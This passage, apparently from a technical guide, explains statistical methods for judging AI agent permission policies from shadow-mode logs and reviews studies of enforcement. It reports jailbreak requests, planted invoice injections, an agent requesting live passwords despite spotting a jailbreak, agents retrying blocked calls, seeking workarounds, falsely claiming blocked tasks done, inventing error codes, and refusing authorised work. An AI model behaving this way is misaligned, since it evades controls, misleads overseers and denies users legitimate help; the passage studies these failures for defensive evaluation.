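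The harm done by a policy learned from a contaminated log depends on the policy it replaces. Many agents start with a blanket permission, and a learned policy that only removes permissions cannot allow anything new. Suppose the finance agent may call all 20 of its tools, and during the observation period it uses 12 of them, one only because of an attack. A policy that permits those 12 keeps a dangerous permission but removes the other eight. It may wrongly deny calls to those eight tools, and the finance team may trust it too much because it looks carefully fitted to the agent's work.

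If the finance team instead starts with a narrow written policy of 11 tools and uses the log to widen it, the same attack gives the agent a new permission. Software can therefore propose removals from a broad policy with little risk of making it more permissive, but a person needs to approve each addition. The reviewer can ask what request led to the logged call and whether a narrower tool would have worked. This is more manageable than reading 10,000 calls, which would take 83 hours at 30 seconds each.

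Replaying tasks can partly show whether an observed action was necessary. Wu and colleagues' software used replays to identify over-privileged actions, then restricted them. In their test, the number of such actions fell by 88.56%, and the skills still completed every legitimate task. A finance team could similarly check whether the 30 database queries from the afternoon of the outage were necessary by repeating a few of the tasks behind them with only the invoice lookup available.

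## What does it mean if an action never occurred during the window?

If the finance agent deletes no records in its 14-day window, it may never delete one, or it may do so too rarely for a deletion to show up in two weeks. The same uncertainty applies to AWS's "sustained zero" of decision flips. A log with no occurrences still puts an upper limit on how often the action occurs, and that limit depends on how many independent chances the agent had to take the action.

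### The rule of three

Suppose each call has the same probability p of being a deletion, whatever the other calls are. The chance that none of n calls is a deletion is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a log without deletions would be very unlikely, so statisticians by convention reject any p that would produce such a log less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

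p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) described this "rule of three" for doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

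For the finance agent's 10,000 calls, the limit is 0.03%, or three deletions per window. The agent makes about 261,000 calls a year at this volume, so a window with no deletions is compatible with up to 78 deletions a year. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) similarly explain that if none of n patients had an adverse reaction, three reactions among another n would be quite possible. The limit is a worst case, and the true number of deletions may be zero.

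The rule also applies to samples that people review. In the earlier example, reviewers checked 300 of the 1,160 refunds that the $200 limit did not flag, and found three that should have been blocked. If they had found none, the rate of bad refunds among the unflagged ones could still have been as high as 1%, or about 12 refunds. Since the limit caught six bad refunds, its recall could then have been as low as a third.

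These limits are slightly lower than those given earlier for AgentGuardian because the Clopper–Pearson intervals used there leave 2.5% at each end, making the upper limit for a zero count about 3.7/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies those intervals to harmful outputs and notes that the lower limit is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful output. A log with no harmful actions therefore cannot show that the risk is above zero.

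Suppose a team lists 20 dangerous actions before the window starts, and the agent takes none of them in 10,000 calls. Adding up the 20 limits of 0.03% gives 0.6%, which is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for compounding pessimism in this way when people combine probabilities. The team can avoid this by treating "any action on the list" as a single event. That event also occurred zero times, so the limit for all 20 actions together is 0.03%. This works only if the team writes the list before it sees the log. If it chose the 20 actions because they were missing from the log, the zero would be guaranteed and provide no evidence.

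### How long a clean record is likely to last

An operator may care less about the rate than about whether the next month will also be clean. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out the answer for software in aircraft and other critical systems. They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant rate. For an observer who starts with no opinion about that rate and sees no failures for a time t₀, the chance of no failure for a further time t is:

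t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 14 days without a deletion, there is a 50% chance of going another 14 days without one, a 32% chance of going another 30 days and a 4% chance of going another year. The team would need 266 days without a deletion to be 95% confident that the next 14 days would also have none.

This formula treats every rate as equally plausible at the start, including very high ones, so it is gloomy for an action that the team has good reason to think is rare. Littlewood and Strigini also give a version that includes prior belief:

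((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

If a is 1, b works like the number of clean days the observer counts in the system's favor before testing begins. Suppose the finance team sets b to 365 for its agent. The estimated chance of a clean year is 50% before the window opens and 51% after 14 clean days, so the estimate still comes almost entirely from what the team believed beforehand.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same thing for much stricter targets. Someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe before testing that the system meets that target, and that belief needs its own evidence. For the finance agent, the best evidence might be that its database account doesn't have permission to delete anything. In that case, the team doesn't need an observation window to estimate how often the agent will delete records.

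Some statisticians prefer to state these beliefs openly rather than rely on a cautious upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that using such limits in later decisions can lead to poor choices. Suppose the team watches one tool for 100 calls and another for 10,000, and sees no misuse of either. The limits are 3% and 0.03%. If the team allocated reviewers by these limits, it would give the less-used tool 100 times the priority per call, although the only known difference is the amount of data.

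### Calls in the same session

The surgical studies counted operations on different patients, but an agent makes calls in sessions, and the calls within a session are related. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agent safety, points out that each step in a trace depends on the steps before it, so bounds that assume independence do not hold. For example, if the finance agent is clearing out duplicate records, it may delete ten in one session and none in the next hundred.

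Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of clustering:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of calls in a session and ρ is the correlation between calls in the same session, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. With 20 calls a session and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the 10,000 calls count as about 950 independent calls and the upper limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.3%.

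| Correlation within a session | Effective number of calls | Upper limit on the rate | Most deletions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 78 |
| 0.1 | 3,450 | 0.09% | 230 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 0.31% | 820 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.60% | 1,560 |

The correction is only approximate here because it is derived from the error in an average rather than from a count of zero. The team can't measure ρ for deletions from a log that contains none, but it could use the value for a similar action that did occur, such as editing records.

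Counting sessions is simpler. None of the 500 sessions included a deletion, so at most 0.6% of sessions do, or about 78 a year. This limit holds however many deletions a session contains, as long as the sessions are independent.

Sessions are sometimes not independent. The agent's 30 database queries during the lookup tool's outage may have come from 30 different sessions, but the outage caused all of them. If an action depends on conditions like an outage, the independent unit is closer to a day than a session. Fourteen days without the action put the upper limit on its frequency at 19% of days, or about 70 days a year.

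### Events that depend on the calendar

Collecting more calls doesn't help with events that depend on the passage of time. Suppose a tax inspector asks for documents about once a month, at no particular time. If the team ran ten copies of the finance agent for 14 days, it would collect 100,000 calls but still cover only 14 days in which the inspector could ask. The cloud roles whose work moved from creating resources to deleting them had a similar problem.

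If events occur at random, with an average interval of T, the chance that a window of length w contains none is e^(−w/T). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the window must be about 3T long, because e^(−3) is about 5%. This is the rule of three applied to time instead of calls.

| Average interval | Chance that 14 days miss a random event | Window for a 95% chance of seeing one | Window certain to include a job on a fixed date |
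|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 63% | 3 months | 31 days |
| One quarter | 86% | 9 months | 92 days |
| One year | 96% | 3 years | 366 days |

The month-end export is different because the team knows when it will happen. A 14-day window with a random start date would include a month-end only 46% of the time, but the team can start the window on the 20th to be sure of including one. A 31-day window is certain to catch the export whatever day it starts, though it would still miss an event that occurs at random about once a month 36% of the time.

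The team can run the year-end accounts on a test copy instead of waiting a year to observe them. It can also rehearse some random events, for instance by switching off the lookup tool for an afternoon. A rehearsal can show which calls the agent makes in that situation, but not how often the situation will arise.

### Kinds of call that are missing from the log

The calculations so far cover only actions that someone has thought of, but a default-deny policy generated from a log also blocks unanticipated calls, which a team can easily overlook. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how a catalogue of everything observed looks like a catalogue of everything that exists.

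The missing mass is the probability that the next call is of a kind never seen in the observation window. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, showed how to estimate it, using a formula that he credits to Alan Turing. Good wrote about animals and species, but the method works for calls and kinds of call. If n₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in a log of N calls, then:

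missing mass ≈ n₁ / N

We can see why by removing one call from the log and treating it as the next to arrive. Its kind is new to the remaining log only if that kind appeared exactly once in the full log. If we repeat this for every call, the share that are new is n₁/N.

Suppose 40 kinds of call appeared exactly once in the finance agent's 10,000 calls. The estimate is that 0.4% of future calls, or about 40 in the next fortnight, will be of kinds not in the log. If these are spread evenly, about 8% of sessions will include at least one. A policy that permitted only the kinds in the log would block all of these calls. Some would be legitimate and some might not be, but the missing mass measures only how many calls will be new, not how many will be legitimate.

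This 0.4% is 13 times the 0.03% from the rule of three, but the two figures are consistent. The 0.03% is an upper limit on the rate of an action, or a list of actions, that the team named in advance. The missing mass is the combined rate of all the kinds of action that happened not to occur, and there may be hundreds of these, each far rarer than 0.03%.

Good also warns that a kind's share of the log is a poor estimate of its true frequency when it appeared only a few times. Kinds that appeared r times should on average be counted as if they had appeared r* times, where:

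r* = (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ

If 40 kinds of action appeared once and 15 appeared twice, each of the 40 should count as 2 × 15 / 40, or 0.75 appearances. Raw frequencies from the log overestimate the combined probability of the observed kinds because they leave none for the kinds that weren't observed.

The estimate becomes more reliable as n₁ grows. If no kind of action appeared exactly once in the log, the estimate is zero, but that doesn't prove the log is complete.

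An operator may also want to know about kinds that appeared too rarely to support a rule. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea in this way, replacing "never seen" with "seen less often than a chosen threshold". Suppose the finance team wants at least three examples of a kind before it will permit it, and eight kinds appeared exactly three times. By Good's formulas, the probability that the next call is of a kind with fewer than three examples is:

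(40 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 8) / 10,000 = 0.94%

Requiring three examples instead of one therefore more than doubles the share of calls that the policy would block.

### How the definition of a kind changes the answer

All of these figures depend on which calls are treated as the same kind. The table's counts are invented, but those in a real log could easily span a similar range.

| Two calls are the same kind if they share | Kinds that appeared once | Estimated missing mass |
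|---|---|---|
| The tool | 1 | 0.01% |
| The tool and the category of each argument, such as a refund of $100 to $200 to an existing customer | 40 | 0.4% |
| The tool and the exact arguments | 6,500 | 65% |

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has this problem when it estimates how often a model's next output will be new. It groups outputs by wording, so two paraphrases of one idea count as different kinds. This inflates the number of kinds that appear only once, so the paper treats its estimates as upper bounds.

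For an agent's policy, it is most useful to count two calls as the same kind if no rule in the policy could treat them differently. The missing mass is then the share of future calls whose kind never appeared in the window. If the policy lists only tools, the finance team should count tools and expect one call in 10,000 to use a tool that never appeared in the window. A policy that listed exact arguments would block 65% of the agent's work, so nobody would use it.

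If the policy permits whole sequences of calls, as a graph of complete paths does, the unit to count is the session, and the log contains only 500 sessions. If 60 sequences appeared once, 12% of future sessions would follow a path that never appeared in the log.

A team could make the missing mass look small by defining kinds of action broadly, but broad kinds also hide harm. For example, an export to a thief might count as the same kind of action as an export to the accountant. If each tool counts as one kind, a missing mass of 0.01% means that the agent will rarely use a tool that didn't appear during the window, but it may still cause serious harm with a familiar one.

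### How far ahead the estimate reaches

As long as the agent's work stays the same, about 0.4% of its calls will be of kinds missing from the original log, whether the team looks one week ahead or one year. The number of different new kinds is harder to predict, and the team needs that number if someone has to review each one and decide whether to permit it.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) sets out both problems and refers to an estimate by Good and Toulmin for the number of new kinds. If the team expects t times as many further calls as the log already contains, the estimate is:

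new kinds ≈ t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − t⁴·n₄ + …

Suppose that in a two-week window, 40 kinds of action appeared once, 15 twice, 8 three times and 5 four times. For the next two weeks, t, the length of the future period divided by the length of the window, is 1, and the first four terms give an estimate of 40 − 15 + 8 − 5, or 28 new kinds. For the rest of the year, t is 25, and the same terms are 1,000, −9,375, 125,000 and −1,953,125. The sum becomes unstable because chance variation in the counts is multiplied by huge numbers.

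Better formulas can extend a forecast of unseen actions only so far. Good and Toulmin's method works for up to as many new observations as the sample already contains. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) presents estimators that reach further, to a multiple of the sample size that grows in proportion to its logarithm, and proves that no method can do better. For a fortnight's log of 10,000 actions, the natural logarithm is about 9. The actual limit also depends on how much error the team will accept, but this figure suggests that the log can't support a forecast for the other 25 fortnights of the year.

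*Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) also finds that predictions become less reliable as the forecast lengthens, and that the simple estimate performs best when the forecast period is no longer than the observation period. The finance team could therefore forecast one fortnight at a time and add each new fortnight's records to the log. After eight weeks, it would have a reasonable basis for predicting the next eight.

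### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

Counting is a slow way to learn about very rare behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is infeasible. By the rule of three, putting an upper limit of one in 100,000 on a rate would take 300,000 clean calls, or nearly 14 months of the finance agent's work. A limit of one in a billion would take about 11,500 years.

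A count also doesn't distinguish a session that almost went wrong from one that was never in danger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to predict failures that have not happened. It measures each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a given behaviour if it answers that query once. A query that gets 999 refusals and one set of instructions for making a poison gas has an elicitation probability of about 0.1%, although most people who tried it once would think it harmless.

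Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular piece of text.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n should exceed, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert that score back into a probability.

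Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, one in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁸ of eliciting the action, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻². A deployment of 100,000 queries would include at least one that elicits the action about one time in ten, even though the action never occurred in the test.

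Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that another model had written to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

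The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

The researchers got better results in a smaller test that is closer to an operator's situation. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a telltale keyword appeared anywhere in them. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would pass 0.5 in 75% of cases. They also had some success in forecasting power-seeking choices, but these were answers to multiple-choice questions, and an agent with real tools may behave differently.

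A shadow mode log isn't enough for this method because it records only one run of each session, not how likely the agent was to do something else. The finance team would have to replay its 500 sessions on a test system. At 100 replays each, that is 50,000 runs, and the team would need a way to check each run for the bad outcome. It might then learn that one customer's request leads the agent to export the accounts in two replays out of 100.

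### Why the forecast can fail

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and their largest forecasts cover three orders of magnitude. Even within those limits, the forecast may miss a dangerous but unusual query, because it depends on the ten highest scores, which may all come from ordinary queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took user prompts marked as toxic and scored each one by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 language models tested. In one case, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

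The finance agent could have the same problem. Suppose one session in 5,000 involves a dispute between two suppliers, and these disputes often lead the agent to send one supplier's records to the other. There is a 90% chance that none of the 500 sessions in the window involves such a dispute, but a 93% chance that at least one of the 13,000 sessions in a year does. If the window contains no disputes, its ten highest scores will all come from ordinary sessions, and a line through them will not account for the effect of disputes.

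Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can compensate when a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones. They instead retrain the model so that its risks follow the line more closely. This reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, and 14-fold for a simulated agent avoiding traps. Few operators can retrain the model behind their agent, so most would have to look for rare kinds of task and add them to the test by hand.

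*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more encouraging results under easier conditions. It used 309 harmful questions with 25 paraphrases of each, and found that 30% of these 7,725 queries were enough to reliably estimate the worst risks in the other 70%. But the second group was only about twice the size of the first, and a random split of the paraphrases would put versions of nearly every question in both groups.

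Testers can also search for the rare event in stages, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They start with random prompts, keep the tenth or so that produce the worst behaviour, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If 10% of prompts pass each of three stages and 20% of the last group reach the target, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The researchers used this method to estimate the chance of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

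But somebody has to define the prompts. Eshra and colleagues generate theirs using random numbers and another language model, and warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. An operator could use the method to compare two models for the finance agent, but not to predict how many bad exports the agent will make next year.

### When the future differs from the window

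Every figure in this section assumes that future calls will resemble those in the window, with the same mix of tasks and users and the same model and tools. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that they knew of no way to use tests in one environment to predict reliability in a different one. If the finance agent serves one office during the window and then goes live in 12 countries, the 10,000 calls provide little evidence about how it will behave in the other 11.

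A change to the agent also weakens the old evidence. Littlewood and Strigini note that when programmers fix a fault, the fix may introduce a worse one, and that the way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the program for a long time without a failure. The same reasoning applies if the finance team switches to a newer model halfway through the window. The calls from the first seven days all came from the old model. With only 5,000 calls from the new one, the upper limit on its deletion rate doubles to 0.06%. To count the earlier calls as well, the team would need evidence that the two models behave alike, such as a replay of the earlier tasks with the new model.

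The observation window is least reliable as a guide to attacks, because attackers choose when to act. The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. If nobody attacked the finance agent during the window, the log contains no evidence about that share, which could be as high as 100% even after a million calls. The number of attempts can also rise suddenly. A thief who learns that an AI agent is handling refunds may send 200 doctored invoices in a morning, after months in which no one sent any.

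The team can learn something about how often attacks succeed by planting some itself. If it hides instructions in 60 invoices and the agent follows none of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the success rate for attacks of that kind. At that rate, a thief who sent 100 such invoices would still have a 99% chance of getting at least one through. A competent thief would also change the wording after each failure, and the team's results don't limit how often different wording would succeed, however many invoices it tests.

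## Does an agent behave the same once rules are enforced?

In shadow mode, a call that breaks the policy still succeeds, and the agent uses the result in its next step. Under enforcement, the agent gets a denial message instead and may do something different. A shadow record therefore predicts what would happen under enforcement only up to the first call in each trace that the policy would have denied.

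### Up to the first denial

Suppose the finance team is testing two rules in shadow mode. The agent may not refund more than $200, and may not enter a refund of more than $200 in the ledger. A customer complains about a double charge of $240, and the agent makes six calls.

| Call | Verdict in shadow mode | What happens under enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | Allow | The same |
| 2. Look up the payment | Allow | The same |
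| 3. Refund $240 | Deny | The gateway blocks the call |
| 4. Enter the refund in the ledger | Deny | Unknown |
| 5. Email the customer to confirm the refund | Allow | Unknown |
| 6. Close the complaint | Allow | Unknown |

Calls 4 to 6 all followed from a refund that went through. Under enforcement, the policy would block that refund, and the number of denials would depend on how the agent responds.

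| Response to the blocked refund | Denials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the case to a person | 1 | The customer waits for approval |
| Repeat the refund three times, then stop | 4 | The customer gets nothing |
| Carry on with calls 4 to 6 | 2 | The customer gets an email about a refund that never happened |

The shadow record shows two would-be denials. Under enforcement, that count is correct only if the agent carries on after the first denial and misinforms the customer. The email also shows that an "allow" verdict after the first would-be denial is no more reliable than a "deny".

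The error grows when the team totals would-be denials over the whole observation period. If 40 of 500 sessions each contain a refund above $200 and a matching ledger entry, the record shows 80 would-be denials, but it supports predicting only that about 40 sessions in 500 would run into a denial. The ledger rule, which accounts for half of the 80, might never block anything, because each of its would-be denials came after a refund that the $200 rule would have stopped. The team should count sessions with at least one would-be denial and read the first would-be denial in each.

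Even this prediction holds only on average, because an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, ran agents with and without enforcement from identical starting points, with the models set to always choose the most likely next word. In 82.8% of pairs, the transcripts matched exactly up to the first call that the policy would stop. The other pairs differed before any call had been denied.

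One early denial can also cause many later failures. In the medical part of the same experiment, the policy blocked the call that registers a patient, and most later calls then failed because no patient was on record. Across all seven subject areas, agents failed 1,918 harmless tasks with enforcement that they solved without it, and in 992 of these the first failure was the blocked registration. A shadow record would have shown the registration and all the calls that relied on it succeeding.

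Some rules depend on evidence that exists only under enforcement. Sankar and colleagues' policy for customer-service agents required the customer to confirm certain changes on a separate screen. The runs without enforcement had no such screen, so a replay could not show whether the customer would have agreed. The replay found 13 calls that lacked proper authority, while enforcement stopped 572 calls across two sets of runs, 338 of which lacked a confirmation. Missing confirmations do not explain the whole gap, since 268 of the stopped calls involved records that did not belong to the customer.

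Replaying recorded runs can still reveal violations without running an agent. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules about sequences of calls this way on published recordings, including 36,700 runs from the AgentDojo security benchmark. But no agent receives a denial in such a test, so it can't show how an agent would respond to one.

### The GAP experiment

*Mind the GAP* compared its three modes (no policy loaded, observe and enforce) on six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5. Each model acted as an assistant in six regulated fields, including clinical trials, school records and legal work. The tools were mock-ups and returned invented personal data.

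For each field, the researchers wrote seven requests for forbidden data and two legitimate requests. Most of the seven used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. In one, the user claims to be a senior official who needs the records immediately. The researchers ran every request with three system prompts, two wordings and all three modes, and repeated each combination three times. This gave 17,420 usable runs over two days in February 2026.

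The main comparisons use the neutral system prompt, with about 252 runs of each model in each mode.

| Comparison with no policy loaded | Result across the six models |
|---|---|
| Observe mode: share of runs with a forbidden call | Changed by at most 2.7 percentage points, not significant for any model |
| Enforce mode: share of runs with a forbidden call | Changed by at most 4.5 points, not significant for any model |
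| Enforce mode: share of runs with a forbidden call and personal data in the answer | Fell by 6 to 31 points, significant for all six |

The paper concludes that enforcement catches harmful calls but has no detectable deterrent effect. However, its measure could hardly have detected one, because a run counts as unsafe once the agent attempts a forbidden call, whether or not the software blocks it. Before that first attempt, an agent in enforce mode has seen no denial, so its situation is almost the same as in observe mode, except that the software removes some personal data from tool results. After the attempt, the run stays unsafe whatever the agent does. A deterrent effect would appear in the number of further forbidden calls the agent makes after a denial, which this comparison leaves out.

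The fall in leaks is a solid but less surprising result, because the software withheld the data that the agents would otherwise have repeated. It is evidence that the blocking worked, but not much evidence of how the agents adapted to it.

The experiment also could not reliably detect changes smaller than 10 to 13 points. The actual threshold was probably higher, because repeated runs of the same request resemble each other and the statistical test treated them as independent. If a rule raised or lowered the rate at which an agent attempted forbidden calls by 5 points, the experiment could have missed the change.

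The runs were short, averaging one to three requests to the model, so a denial had little chance to disrupt a longer plan. About 78% of the runs involved requests for forbidden data, whereas most of the finance agent's work is legitimate. Newer versions have since replaced all six models.

In shadow mode, an agent may rely on access controls that aren't being enforced. In one transcript, Claude identified a request as a jailbreak in its written reasoning, but decided to use the tools anyway and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission." It then requested four live passwords and keys. The software blocked these requests because the run was in enforce mode. In shadow mode they would have succeeded, because the controls would only have logged them.

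### What agents do after a denial

Longer tasks give an agent time to recover from a denial or to waste effort on it. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. Each model attempted every task once without enforcement, once with denials that gave no reason, and once with denials that named the broken rule and suggested what to do.

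| | No enforcement | Denial without a reason | Denial with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 1,390 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | None | 983 | 719 |
| Denials followed by the same call again | None | 30% | 22% |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | None | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Denials without reasons significantly reduced task completion (p = 0.007). When denials came with reasons, completion fell by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21), although the data are also compatible with a fall of about five points. There is stronger evidence that giving reasons led to more recoveries (p = 0.02). Agents completed the task in about 75% of runs where they recovered from a denial, compared with about 35% of runs where they were denied and never recovered.

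When a team starts enforcing rules, it therefore also deploys the wording of its denial messages. Shadow mode can't test that wording because the agent never sees the messages.

Nearly all the decline in completed tasks came from the shop, where success fell by about eight points. One of the shop rules was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls, which may partly explain the drop.

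Other tests on τ²-bench found smaller or more favourable effects. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), enforcement blocked something in 105 of 492 combinations of task and model, and task success held up in those cases. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the checks it tested. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking a call can even raise success, because a bad change to a database may leave the agent with no way to finish the task. These results are compatible with Sankar and colleagues', because the effect depends on how many of the blocked calls were needed to complete the task. Blocking a forbidden call does not lower the success rate if that call would have made the task fail anyway.

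Coding agents on much longer tasks lost more. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, built on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 89 programming tasks, three times each. The strictest setting limited downloads to a fixed list of 205 internet domains, made most folders read-only and removed administrator rights. The agents got no warning and saw only an ordinary system error when they hit a restriction. These settings restrict the computer rather than tool calls, but in both cases the agent has to deal with a step that no longer works.

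Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Success rates fell by between 7.1 points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5), and costs rose by between 16% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 167% (Grok 4.5). The restrictions made seven tasks impossible. For the other 82, the researchers recorded how each run ended.

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
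| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up. When the researchers ran two tasks 100 times under the restrictions with GPT-5.6 Luna, the typical cost roughly tripled. Nearly all of the increase came from finding a permitted alternative, such as building a missing program from its source code. In one task, the success rate stayed at 84%, so a team that tracked only completion would have missed the extra cost.

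Agents also repeated blocked requests. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 network denials each. In shadow mode the first request would have gone through and most of the repeats probably would not have happened, so the count of would-be denials could be far below the number under enforcement.

Without running an agent, Davidovich and colleagues could predict which tasks the restrictions would make harder. They replayed each task's published solution under the restrictions. For the 50 tasks where it still worked, agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the 32 tasks where it failed but another solution existed, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. An operator can similarly use a shadow record to identify tasks in which an action would be denied, but only live runs can show how much the success rate will fall.

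Models also differ in how they respond when a tool refuses a request. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that the available documents could not answer, and had the search tool refuse and explain why. With these refusals, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models admitted that they could not answer in 83.7% of cases, up from 24.4%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, although an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%. A search tool with no answer differs from a policy that withholds permission, but the result suggests that a newer model may not respond to denials as an older one did.

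An agent may also stop when it doesn't need to. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice telling them to keep out. Some Claude Code agents declined even when their instructions said the owner had authorised the check, because they gave the notice more weight.

An agent may give a false report after a denial. *Mind the GAP* reports that some models claimed to have completed tasks that the software had blocked, but it did not measure how often. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) found that agents caught between conflicting constraints invented explanations such as error codes. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites one study, not yet replicated, in which blocking unsafe calls was not enough to get tasks completed safely, because agents looked for other ways to reach the same goal.

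### Continuing a trace after a denial

A team can study these responses on a test system before it enforces any rules. *ActPlane* (2026) replays a recorded trace, gives the live agent the enforcement software's feedback, and checks whether the agent returns to compliance within five more tool steps.

The finance team could restore its test system to the moment before the $240 refund, return a denial, and let the agent continue. Repeating this 20 times would give the team a rough idea of how often the agent passes the case to a person, retries the refund, or sends a false confirmation. The team could also compare two wordings of the denial.

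This covers only the sessions the team chooses, and someone has to simulate the customer's replies. Five steps would also be too few to reveal the kind of loss Davidovich and colleagues found, where agents kept working until they ran out of time.

### Comparing the two modes at random

To measure the effect of enforcement in live use, the team can randomly assign each session to shadow mode or enforcement before it starts. Both groups use the same model, prompt, tools and policy. If the team instead compared two weeks of shadow mode with the next two weeks of enforcement, month-end might fall in only one period, and the team could not separate its effect from that of enforcement. Rules against irreversible harm should be enforced in both groups.

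*Mind the GAP* instructed the models in every mode to read the reason for any denial and adjust. If the finance team added such an instruction only to the enforcement group's prompt, the groups would differ from the first call, and the comparison would measure the effect of the instruction as well as that of the rules.

A blocked refund may also bring the customer back the next day, in a session that would not have happened in shadow mode. If the team assigns customers rather than sessions to groups, both visits stay in the same group and the second counts against enforcement. The team will need a larger sample if many customers have several sessions, because sessions from the same customer, like related calls in the observation window, each add less information than independent ones.

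The team should judge whether a task was completed by checking the outcome, such as whether the money arrived, because the agent's report may be wrong. Reviewers should not know which group a session belongs to. They also need a rule for scoring requests that should fail, because a policy that stops a fraudulent refund has worked correctly even though the agent did not do what the customer asked.

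The number of sessions depends on how small a change the team wants to detect. Suppose the agent completes 90% of its tasks in shadow mode, and the team wants to know if enforcement reduces this to 87%. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For completion rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is:

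n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.90 and 0.87, this gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

The two groups together need about 3,540 sessions, or 14 weeks of the finance agent's work. In two weeks, with 250 sessions in each group, the team could reliably detect only a fall to about 81% or lower.

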